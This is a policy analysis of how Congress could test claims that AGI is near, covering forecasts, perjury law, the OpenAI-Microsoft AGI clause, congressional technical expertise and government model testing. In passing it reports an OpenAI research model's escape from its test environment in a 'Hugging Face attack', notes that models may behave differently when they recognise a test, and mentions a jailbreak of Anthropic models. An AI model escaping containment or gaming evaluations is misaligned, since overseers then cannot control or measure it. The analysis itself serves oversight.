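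The earliest dates usually concern AI research rather than AGI as a whole. OpenAI aims to build, by March 2028, an AI system that can advance AI research. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he lists several ways the extrapolation could be wrong. A system that can advance AI research might soon produce one that could do most jobs, but a person could accept OpenAI's date and still expect AGI, as the charter defines it, much later.

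In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, the median expert forecast AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, forecast it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of that probability was 80%. Their answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than 50%. The survey's standard for AGI was also much stricter than the charter's, since a system would fail if top professionals in even one non-physical occupation could still outperform it. The survey preceded GPT-6 Astra and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

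Recent predictions have been wrong in both directions. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network for hacking tests and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

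*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, overestimated the length of tasks that AI could complete. Naam notes that it projected that by late 2026 models would finish software tasks that take people months, but METR's latest figure at that time, for GPT-6 Astra, was about a week. However, Mowshowitz says the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

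## How far a committee can test a claim that AGI is near

Senator Richard Blumenthal has called the date of AGI's arrival "the 64 billion dollar question", according to TIME. A sceptic might tell his colleagues not to bother asking it, and would argue as follows:

1. People do not agree on what AGI means.
2. Experts disagree about when it will arrive.
3. The best evidence belongs to the companies trying to build it.
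4. Therefore, a committee cannot judge a claim that AGI is near.

In September 2026, a reporter asked Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican in Congress, whether Congress should act on AI before the end of the year. "It's too complex a subject," he said, according to *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026).

All three premises are broadly true, but they don't support such a sweeping conclusion.

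### What the premises show

A committee can get around the first premise by writing a definition into its question. It could use the one in OpenAI's charter, asking whether a model outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and name the jobs it means. Companies have agreed on a definition when money depended on it. A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer at the time, reportedly said that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. That is a strange way to define intelligence, but it let the two companies use figures in any dispute over whether OpenAI had reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the definition to documents OpenAI gave investors.

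On the second premise, experts disagree much more about the future than about the test results. ARC Prize and OpenAI, for example, agreed on GPT-6 Astra's score but not on what it meant. A committee can legislate without deciding which forecaster is right. If credible experts see even a 10% chance of AGI within three years, a law requiring developers to report accidents may be worth passing now, because it would do little harm if they turned out to be wrong. The disagreement among experts is a good reason to doubt any witness who claims to be certain when AGI will arrive.

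The third premise is a reason to issue a subpoena, because a committee can compel companies to produce existing records. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, attached to his September testimony an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. They wrote that the companies held "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do and had only weak obligations to share it with governments.

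Even those records might not settle the question. METR's staff had access to Anthropic's data and employees, yet reasonable analyses of the company's recent speed-up gave very different answers. If people with that much access can't agree on the present pace, a committee is unlikely to work out from the same records when AGI will arrive.

The sceptic could make a better argument by dropping all three premises. A *Washington Post* editorial, quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, objected that AI insiders have no "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become". This objection would hold even if everyone agreed on a definition and the companies published everything, because a committee cannot subpoena a model that nobody has built.

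A committee probably cannot decide whether AGI is near, but it can establish what a company has measured, what its leaders believe and what they have told other people. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, built her testimony around topics on which she saw a gap between discussion inside leading AI companies and public discussion (Toner, 2024). A committee could use a particular company's own documents to check whether that gap exists there now.

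### The chief executive who swears that AGI is eighteen months away

Suppose the chief executive of Larkfield, the fictional developer from the earlier example, testifies under oath to a Senate committee in March 2027. She says AGI is eighteen months away, in September 2028, and makes several other statements to support this.

| What she says | What kind of statement it is | What could show that it was false when she made it |
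|---|---|---|
| "Our best model finished 70% of our office-work test without help." | Fact | The raw test results |
| "Our research team expects AGI within eighteen months." | Fact about other people's beliefs | The team's forecasts, and interviews with its members |
| "We have told our investors the same thing." | Fact | Investor presentations and filings |
| "The model reasons as well as a good analyst." | Opinion | Evidence that she did not think so |
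| "AGI is eighteen months away." | Forecast | Evidence that she did not expect it |

Two federal laws could apply. One of them, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in an investigation or review that a congressional committee has authorised, even if the witness is not under oath. The maximum sentence is normally five years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), prosecutors must show that the speaker intended to deceive and either knew the statement was false or chose not to know. If the chief executive suspected what her research team's forecasts contained, she therefore couldn't protect herself by refusing to open them.

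A statement is material if it could influence the body that hears it, even if it persuades nobody. A predicted date for AGI would easily qualify before a committee considering an AI bill. The law also covers companies, so Larkfield itself could face a charge over false written answers. The law probably doesn't cover OpenAI's August 2026 reply to Greg Casar, because he and his colleagues wrote without a committee's authority.

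The perjury law, 18 U.S.C. 1621, applies only to statements under oath. It punishes a witness who willfully states "any material matter which he does not believe to be true". It is harder to use than section 1001 because prosecutors traditionally need two witnesses to the falsehood, or one witness and supporting evidence. For a forecast, that might mean a colleague who heard the chief executive privately give a much later date, supported by one of her emails.

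Neither law makes it a crime to be wrong about the future, so she would not break either one merely because September 2028 passed without AGI. But in making the forecast she also tells the committee what she believes, and she can lie about that. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about statements to investors. It held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that an opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it or if it contains a false fact. A court would not have to follow *Omnicare* in a case about congressional testimony, though it might find the reasoning useful.

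A prosecution based on the forecast alone would still be very difficult. *Perjury Under Federal Law* (Doyle, 2010) notes that the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone described perjury as swearing "wilfully, absolutely and falsely", and few people speak absolutely about the future. Her statements about test results and investors would be a stronger basis for prosecution. Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to Congress about when work on a planned Trump building in Moscow had ended. That was a past event, and emails contradicted his account.

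The wording of the question matters too. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer truthfully answered that his company had once had one, but didn't mention his own. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction because the answer was literally true and the lawyer should have pressed him. A senator who asks "Do you expect AGI soon?" and accepts "The whole field is moving very fast" has no answer that could later be proved false.

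Withholding information is similarly hard to punish. Section 1001 also covers concealment, but only if the speaker had a legal duty to disclose, according to the Congressional Research Service. So the chief executive could give her optimistic date and leave out a pessimistic board paper, unless a question or subpoena called for it.

### Records that would show whether she meant it

Larkfield's internal forecasts would be the best evidence. Suppose one from January 2027 gave a 15% chance of AGI by September 2028 and a 50% chance by 2032. Based on that forecast, the chief executive could honestly have told the committee that AGI *could* be eighteen months away, but she said that it *is*. The forecast would not prove that she lied, because she might think her researchers are too cautious. But the committee could ask whether she had read it, and why her date was four years earlier than the date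 by which her researchers gave AGI a 50% chance.

If an executive tells a committee when she expects AGI, board papers would show whether she gave her directors the same date. Her private messages could show this too, if she kept them. If she told the directors in February to plan for AGI in the early 2030s, then gave the committee an earlier date in March, she would have to explain what changed in a month.

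Spending plans are harder to interpret. A company that expected AGI in eighteen months would order as many chips as it could, but so would one that just expected more customers. Hiring plans may be more revealing. If Larkfield planned to keep recruiting junior programmers until 2031, the committee could ask what it expected them to do after 2028. There could be an innocent explanation, such as that the personnel department didn't know about the forecast.

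Lawyers fill regulatory and investor filings with warnings, so a sentence such as "we may never develop AGI" might only be there to protect the company from lawsuits. Financial projections are better evidence, because somebody had to choose the numbers. If the projections Larkfield gave its lenders showed steady growth until 2032 and no sign of a machine that could do most jobs, either the company did not believe the eighteen-month forecast or it had not thought about what the forecast meant for its business.

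A sincere forecast can still be a poor one, so the committee should also ask how good the company's earlier forecasts were. Suppose Larkfield's researchers had made 40 forecasts about different tests over two years, each with 80% confidence. About 32 should have come true. If only 20 did, bad luck would be very unlikely to explain the shortfall, unless the forecasts all depended on the same few models. The committee would then have good reason to give less weight to the chief executive's eighteen-month forecast.

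### The forecast William Saunders gave the Senate

Saunders told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024 that there were "still significant gaps to close" but that he thought it "plausible that an AGI system could be built in as little as three years". He used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which he explained as AI that could act on its own for long periods and do most human jobs.

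This is a much weaker claim than saying AGI will arrive in 2027. "As little as" makes three years the early end of a range, and "plausible" could mean a 10% or a 50% chance. He also spoke of when someone could build such a system, which might be well before it was cheap or reliable enough for employers to use.

Saunders's three years end on 17 September 2027. By early December 2026, with just over nine months left, no model appeared to meet his definition. Fable 5 had succeeded on fewer than one in six of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. But GPT-6 Astra could reportedly finish week-long tasks, which were far beyond any model available when he testified. His claim therefore looks more reasonable now than it probably did to many who heard it. Getting from one in six projects to most jobs in the time left would still require extraordinary progress, especially on work that a computer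 cannot check.

Saunders called AGI by September 2027 plausible, so he will not have been wrong if it hasn't arrived by then. A senator could have made the forecast more useful by asking him how probable he thought it was and what result would change his mind.

His testimony also included a factual claim that senators could have checked that day against OpenAI's announcement from earlier that month. Saunders said that OpenAI's new model, o1, went from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to "winning a gold medal". According to the announcement, a version with extra training in programming scored around the middle of the field under contest conditions, which allowed 50 submissions per problem, and passed the gold-medal mark when allowed 10,000. Saunders had no obvious reason to mislead the senators, and he may simply have shortened the result. But he offered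 the claim as his evidence of rapid progress, just before his forecast.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play it down

A company that needs tens of billions of dollars for data centres has a reason to say AGI is near. It might also hope that frightened legislators will write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. But if it expects the rules to hurt its business, it has a reason to say AGI is a long way off.

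David Evan Harris, who had worked on Meta's responsible AI team, told the 2024 hearing that chief executives publicly asked for regulation while technology lobbyists tried to kill or weaken every AI bill (*Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety, transparency*). A committee could test his claim by comparing what a company told investors, senators and state legislators in the same month.

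OpenAI once had a more unusual motive to declare AGI early, because under its agreements with Microsoft, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft could gain from disputing the declaration. Neither company's motive depended on what it thought about the technology.

Several House Republicans questioned the motives behind Sam Altman's and Dario Amodei's calls for slower development in September 2026. Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist at New York University who founded a software company, said he saw "a false sense of urgency". He said any executive predicting doom could stop the work at his own company, so "there's something else going on there". Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected that big companies wanted the government to suppress their competitors. President Trump went further, calling the idea that AI threatens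 humanity "a HOAX", Prior reported.

Other Republicans took the warnings more seriously. Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House AI task force, wanted Congress to act before AI had "a Chernobyl moment". He read Trump's post as an objection to excessive regulation, not to all oversight.

Downing's question may have an answer that doesn't involve bad faith. According to The Week, the journalist Ian Prasad Philbrick wrote in *Slate* that some developers have convinced themselves to continue because they think less careful rivals would otherwise be left to build AI alone. They may well believe this, but the belief is also very convenient for someone who wants to keep building AI. Knott's suspicion is easier to test. If he is right, a company's lobbying files might include messages about which rules would hurt smaller competitors.

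Proving a motive would not show that the forecast was wrong. People who doubt the warnings can have interests too. The *Washington Post*, which urged scepticism, belongs to Jeff Bezos, who co-founded an AI company in 2025.

### Scientists outside the companies

The main reply to Downing and Knott is that scientists with no AI company to promote give similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his early work on the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 and has warned about the technology since. On 16 September 2026 he spoke at a private briefing in the Capitol at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent.

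Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set meaningful limits, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act Before AI Becomes* (2026). He said that superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, was once predicted to be 30 to 50 years away, and that many researchers now expected it within a few years. He also said that AI had started to design better AI.

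He gave 2027 as an estimate of how long Congress had to act, not as a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A committee could most easily examine the claim that AI is designing better AI. Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude leads is relevant evidence, and the underlying ratings would show what the company counts as leading.

Hinton's independence makes it less likely that he is trying to sell something, but it also means he can't see the companies' internal results. He reports that researchers now expect superintelligence in a few years, but some of those researchers may work for the companies whose motives Downing distrusts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also started from what the companies were saying about the danger when he compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette in the AP report that WPXI carried. A committee should ask independent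 scientists how much of their view rests on evidence that didn't come from the developers.

One speaker at the briefing, Ajeya Cotra, could help with this because she was one of the three people who had reviewed OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, evidence that most senators had only seen in summaries. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported beforehand that the other planned speakers were Cotra and the physicist Max Tegmark.

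But the event did little for anyone outside the room. It produced no sworn testimony or public transcript, and only one Republican senator, John Kennedy, attended, according to NBC, as cited by Fourlis (2026) in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. A public hearing with the same speakers would have let the doubters question them on the record.

### Ways to get an independent judgement

Hearing opposing expert witnesses is the quickest option. A committee can call someone who expects AGI by 2028 and someone who expects it after 2050, and ask both which measurements they accept. This could show quite precisely where they disagree, for instance over whether progress in programming will carry over to other work, but it is unlikely to show who is right. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, debate the risks for eight weeks, and the two groups'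 estimates hardly moved. Hearing one witness from each side can also make opinion look evenly divided when it isn't.

A standing panel of specialists would have more time than a committee. It could adopt a definition of AGI in advance, apply it to each important model and keep a public record of its members' forecasts. Applying the definition would settle whether a particular model met it, which a hearing cannot do. Qualified members would be hard to find, because many of the people who know most about frontier models have worked for the developers or own shares in them. The panel would also need access to the models and test results, and without a law it would depend on the companies for both.

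Government testing is the best way to find out what an existing model can do. A testing body can run the same tasks on every developer's models and track how quickly the results change. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's AI safety institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test new models before and after release. That September, Saunders asked Congress to make third-party testing a legal requirement, with the results shared. Even compulsory tests would cover only the abilities that somebody had thought to test, and a model might perform differently if it recognised the test. The results could provide better data for a forecast of AGI, but the forecast would still require judgment.

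The fourth option comes from the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that "an independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft 2025). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that they had not changed the contract's definition of AGI or the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it.

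The panel appears to have lasted about six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison inferred that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. Only the full contract, which a committee could subpoena, would confirm this.

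OpenAI declared in September 2026 that the AGI era had begun, about five months after the clause apparently ended. Under the 2025 agreement, Microsoft might have asked whether that was a formal declaration, and a panel might have had to rule on it. Without the clause, nobody had to verify OpenAI's announcement.

Even a working panel would have been a poor substitute for a public one, because it could have settled only whether OpenAI had met a condition in a private contract, and the public might never have seen the definition or the reasoning. But a committee could copy two features of the arrangement. The parties set the definition before the dispute began, and they left the verdict to someone other than the company making the claim.

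### Questions to ask instead of "Is this AGI?"

A chief executive can answer yes or no to "Is this AGI?" without saying anything a committee could check. The following questions are harder to evade because most of them are about past events or whether a document exists.

- What written definitions of AGI appear in your contracts, board papers and staff bonus schemes, and when did each one last change?
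- When did your company last forecast the date at which a model would meet one of those definitions? What probability did it give for each year, and who received it?
- What did your company predict a year ago about the models it has today, and which of those predictions were wrong?
- What share of the tasks in your own tests of paid work did your best model finish without human help, counting every failed run?
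- Which research tasks that your staff did a year ago does a model now do without anyone checking the result? How much sooner do whole projects finish?
- What date for AGI, if any, have you given your board, your investors and your lenders in the past twelve months?
- Does any contract, safety policy or payment change if your company declares that it has built AGI? Who decides, and who can overrule that decision?
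- What evidence about the pace of your progress have you withheld from outside reviewers, and may this committee's experts read it in private?
- What result in the next six months would make you move your own forecast by more than a year?

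## How much technical expertise Congress has and where it matters

A developer could answer all of a committee's questions and leave it no better informed if nobody there could tell a careful answer from an evasive one. An inquiry into an AI developer needs people who understand the technology, know how to investigate, can judge which experts to believe, and know what a law could do about the problem. People who say that Congress lacks expertise usually mean the first of these. Few people have all four skills. An engineer who can read an agent's logs may not know how to question a hostile witness, and a former prosecutor may not think to ask how many attempts a test allowed.

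| Kind of expertise | To learn what happened | To learn what the company knew | To learn what the technology can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the technology | Needed to read logs | Helps with jargon | Essential |
| Knowing how to investigate | Essential | Essential | Needed to get the full test results |
| Knowing whom to believe | Needed when accounts conflict | Needed to weigh recollections | Essential, because experts disagree |
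| Knowing what law could do | Shows which facts bear on a bill | Shows what knowledge should create a duty to act | Shows which abilities a law would have to measure |

Congress is strongest in drafting legislation, since both chambers employ lawyers who draft bills full time. Committees can get outside technical help for a particular task, as the Senate Intelligence Committee did when it gave Russian account data to outside analysts. It is harder to get outside help in judging whom to believe, because a committee must first decide which advisers to trust.

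### The Office of Technology Assessment

Long before frontier AI, Congress worried about depending on experts with a stake in its decisions. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often took advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Members also felt outmatched by the executive branch's experts. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as its own source of technical advice.

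A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, set policy for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Committee chairs could request a study, for themselves or on behalf of the ranking member. OTA relied heavily on contractors and outside panels to supplement its staff, which Congress capped at 143 from 1985. It explained policy options and their likely effects but did not recommend one. In 23 years it produced about 750 assessments and other papers, and its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995.

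The most common complaint was that OTA was slow. A full assessment could take 18 months or more, so some arrived after Congress had decided. Many Republicans also thought OTA was biased, especially after it studied the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Experts from the missile defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the study's accuracy. OTA's director asked three other analysts to review it, and they praised it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that the three were unsympathetic to missile defence. Members of Congress still disagreed about whom to believe even though they had their own experts.

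Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) the following year as part of a drive for smaller government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, said OTA had done a good job but that other agencies could do the same work. One of them was the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that its head, Charles Bowsher, said taking on OTA's work during GAO's own budget and staff cuts was "not too feasible". An attempt to move OTA's analysts to the Congressional Research Service failed, and GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002.

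### The support agencies and committee staff

In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team. It had 129 people in July 2022, up from 49 in fiscal year 2019 (GAO 2022). GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025 and reported 42 PhDs on staff. By then the team had published 32 technology assessments. It can also review a draft bill or help Congress prepare for a hearing, sometimes within 24 hours, and it gave 90 such consultations in 2024.

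It is less clear how many of these people understand frontier AI. GAO's examples of their expertise are microbiology, materials chemistry and aerospace engineering, though a separate laboratory with 15 staff helps with reports on AI. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 technology assessments that GAO has finished or begun since 2019. Eight have AI in the title and cover subjects such as medical diagnosis, cybersecurity and the training of generative models. Judging by the titles, none is mainly about whether developers can control AI agents.

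The team's technical advice has reached Congress in time to inform a vote at least once. When members were debating the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, the team gave them more than 70 policy options and briefed committees in private. The final law reflected many of the team's recommendations, according to Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023), though members might have chosen some of the same policies anyway.

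GAO as a whole is shrinking. Its appropriation has been flat since fiscal year 2024 while its costs have risen. Orice Williams Brown, its acting head, told senators in April 2026 that even the 5.9% budget increase she wanted would support only 3,210 full-time posts, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024. FedScoop reported that more than 120 employees left in a first round of early retirements and buyouts.

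A House committee voted in May 2026 to cut GAO's funding by $200 million, to $611.9 million. The White House had been attacking GAO for investigating whether the administration had unlawfully withheld money, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). Congress could lose some of its technical advisers over a dispute unrelated to technology. The cut may not happen, though. A year earlier, Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025) described a plan to halve GAO's budget, but Congress kept it level.

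The table gives the main sources of help that Congress pays for. The budget figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026).

| Source of help | Size or budget | Use in an AI inquiry | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's science team | 175 staff projected for 2025 | Technical advice and reviews of federal agencies | No general right to a company's internal records |
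| Congressional Research Service | $136.1 million in fiscal year 2026 | Legal and policy research | Does not investigate companies or test models |
| House committees, except Appropriations | $184.8 million in fiscal year 2026 | Investigations, with subpoena power | The budget covers every subject, not just technology |
| Senate committees, except Appropriations | $222.4 million in fiscal year 2026 | Investigations, with subpoena power | The same |

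The majority that closed OTA also cut House committee staff by about a third in 1995, and staffing has stayed well below its earlier level. For fiscal year 2027, the House requested 14% more funding for its committees other than Appropriations, but the bill its Appropriations Committee approved would give them 5.4% less.

Pay makes it harder for Congress to recruit engineers. The House capped staff salaries at $212,100 in 2023, far below what a senior researcher can earn at an AI company. Committees may do better to recruit people who can understand a test report and recognise a bad one than to compete for people who could build a frontier model.

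### Fellowships and who pays for them

Fellowships bring some technical people into Congress for a limited time, usually with outside funding. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in both Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, trains mid-career conservative staff. Its director of AI policy, Samuel Hammond, says aides come to him with little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI", according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

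The funding is controversial. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Horizon's main backer was Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics said its fellows drew attention to distant catastrophes and to licensing rules that could suit the largest developers. Horizon said it did not steer its fellows' policy work. *Politico* also found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for another group of AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

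None of this shows that a particular fellow gave slanted advice, and an office with no technical staff may get worse advice from lobbyists. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying across all issues in 2025, and Google spent $16.5 million. Offices could reduce the risk of slanted advice by disclosing who pays each fellow and keeping fellows off inquiries into their funders. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, thinks the fellowships do some good but asks why Congress relies on private money when it "can just hire it itself".

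### What lay members found out about Boeing

Members of Congress can investigate a technical failure without knowing how to design the technology. In 2019, a House committee with no such expertise among its members began to uncover how a flight control system on the Boeing 737 MAX had failed. People who blame weak oversight on ignorance often cite a hearing from the previous year, in which Mark Zuckerberg answered "Senator, we run ads" when Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook could keep going if users didn't pay.

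Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, wrong readings from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee investigated for 18 months. It held five public hearings, collected about 600,000 pages of records, and interviewed about two dozen employees of Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies aircraft.

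The majority staff's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), traces the failure through records that a careful reader can follow without an engineering degree:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and he called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.
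- In 2013 Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because a new one might require more certification work and pilot training.
- In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the new model.

Members needed engineers to explain MCAS, but they could compare the ten-second and four-second figures themselves. The most important skill was checking each document against what Boeing had told the FAA at the time.

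In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems. Republicans on the committee did not join the majority's report, but their leaders sponsored the House version of the reforms. The inquiry did not determine whether anyone had committed a crime. Prosecutors charged one Boeing pilot with deceiving the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

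### What an AI committee would lack

The Boeing committee had an advantage that an AI committee would not have. Flight recorders had preserved the last minutes of both flights, and government accident investigators had taken custody of the recorders. OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack are comparable in some ways, but OpenAI kept them and decided who could read them.

The FAA's certification files showed what Boeing had disclosed to its regulator, so investigators could look for what the company had left out. No federal agency had to approve the research model behind the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI ran it. A committee could compare OpenAI's conduct with its safety framework, but OpenAI wrote that framework and can change it.

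Aviation has settled engineering standards. Its rules define catastrophic failures and require them to be extremely improbable, which regulators usually interpret as about one per billion flight hours. There is no comparable agreed limit on how often an AI agent may escape its test environment. A committee can establish that an escape happened, but it has no accepted standard for deciding whether the developer's precautions were good enough.

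The Boeing committee also had an easier question, because it was the FAA's job to decide whether the repaired 737 MAX was safe. The agency cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. A committee that asks whether a developer's next model will be safe has no such agency to rely on.

Limited technical knowledge is a poor excuse for Congress failing to find out what happened or what a company knew. It is a bigger obstacle to establishing what a model can do, where Congress also lacks agreed standards. It does not explain the lack of legislation very well either. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, published a draft law of nearly 270 pages with the Democrat Lori Trahan in June 2026, but by December Congress still had no consensus on what to pass. Josh Hawley proposed liability rules despite being uncertain about existential risk.

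### Research on staff and witnesses

Political scientists have studied staff and witnesses more than technical expertise itself. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson et al., 2020) found that members with more experienced legislative staff tended to be more effective at advancing their bills. The staff may not be the cause, because experienced people may prefer to work for effective members.

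*Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (Bolton and Thrower, 2016) compared presidents' use of executive orders from 1905 to 2013. Before the mid-1940s, when Congress had little capacity of its own, presidents issued more orders when the opposing party controlled it. After Congress gained capacity, they issued fewer orders under opposition control. This is consistent with the idea that presidents have more freedom to act alone when Congress is weak, though many other things also changed in the 1940s.

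*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) provides the most direct evidence about hearings, using data on more than 74,000 hearings and 755,000 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. It found that the amount of analytical information varied by type of witness, and that partisan considerations affected whom committees turned to. A committee with better technical staff might therefore still choose witnesses for political reasons. None of these studies tested whether having an engineer on staff improves hearings, so the case for hiring engineers rests mostly on particular inquiries.

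### Witnesses with something to sell

Committees often learn about technical subjects from the companies they oversee. At a June 2026 hearing on AI and cybersecurity, a House Homeland Security subcommittee heard from a Google vice president, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, the chief executive of the security company Corridor, and an analyst from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

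The witnesses knew their subject. Google's Sandra Joyce reported that her team had found criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw, the first time it had seen evidence of this. She also recommended a four-step approach to defence pioneered by Google. Corridor's Jack Cable, formerly of the federal cybersecurity agency, said that coding agents given the right security instructions introduced 60% fewer vulnerabilities across Corridor's customers. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) identifies Corridor as a seller of software for securing AI-written code.

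Both witnesses may be right, but each described a problem and then promoted their employer's solution. A committee with one capable technical aide could have asked beforehand for the data behind the 60% figure, including how Corridor chose the customers and counted the flaws. Excluding company witnesses also has drawbacks, as Hawley's September hearing showed.

Nonprofit evaluators have fewer commercial interests, but they depend on companies for access. OpenAI and Anthropic showed METR evidence only on terms that limited what METR could publish. A committee does not need the company's consent, so it could subpoena an evaluator's unredacted report from the company and ask the evaluator to explain it in a closed session.

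### Relying on the government's own tests

The federal government has evaluators at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. In 2025, CAISI published the results of its tests on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It could run these tests without permission because DeepSeek had released the models' weights. It needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased American models.

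In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee that heard from Google, said the order directed three departments to develop classified tests of AI's cyber abilities and a voluntary program for early government access to new models. Classified results may be better informed than public ones, but fewer congressional staff can read them and independent experts usually can't check them.

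Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including foreign employees in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern. This was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The department restored Mythos 5 to some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after negotiating privately with Anthropic. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

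On 3 August, five Democratic senators sent nine questions to six senior administration officials in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), requesting an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked which agencies assess a model's risk, what legal authority the government relies on, how it distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an ability that creates unacceptable risk, and whether independent experts could take part in testing.

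The account of the shutdown comes from the administration's opponents. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, criticizes the administration in its title. But the senators conceded that the security concerns may have been real. They could not tell whether the jailbreak justified shutting down two models worldwide, and that difficulty was not partisan. The administration had a reason to present the jailbreak as serious, while Anthropic had a reason to present it as minor.

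More general knowledge of AI would not have helped the senators much. They needed the finding itself and someone independent to try to reproduce it on Anthropic's models, and preferably on a competitor's too. Singling out Anthropic would look more reasonable if only its models had the flaw. The senators could also have asked GAO to review how Commerce made the decision. GAO has a statutory right to most agency records, although it might still have needed outside help to test the jailbreak.

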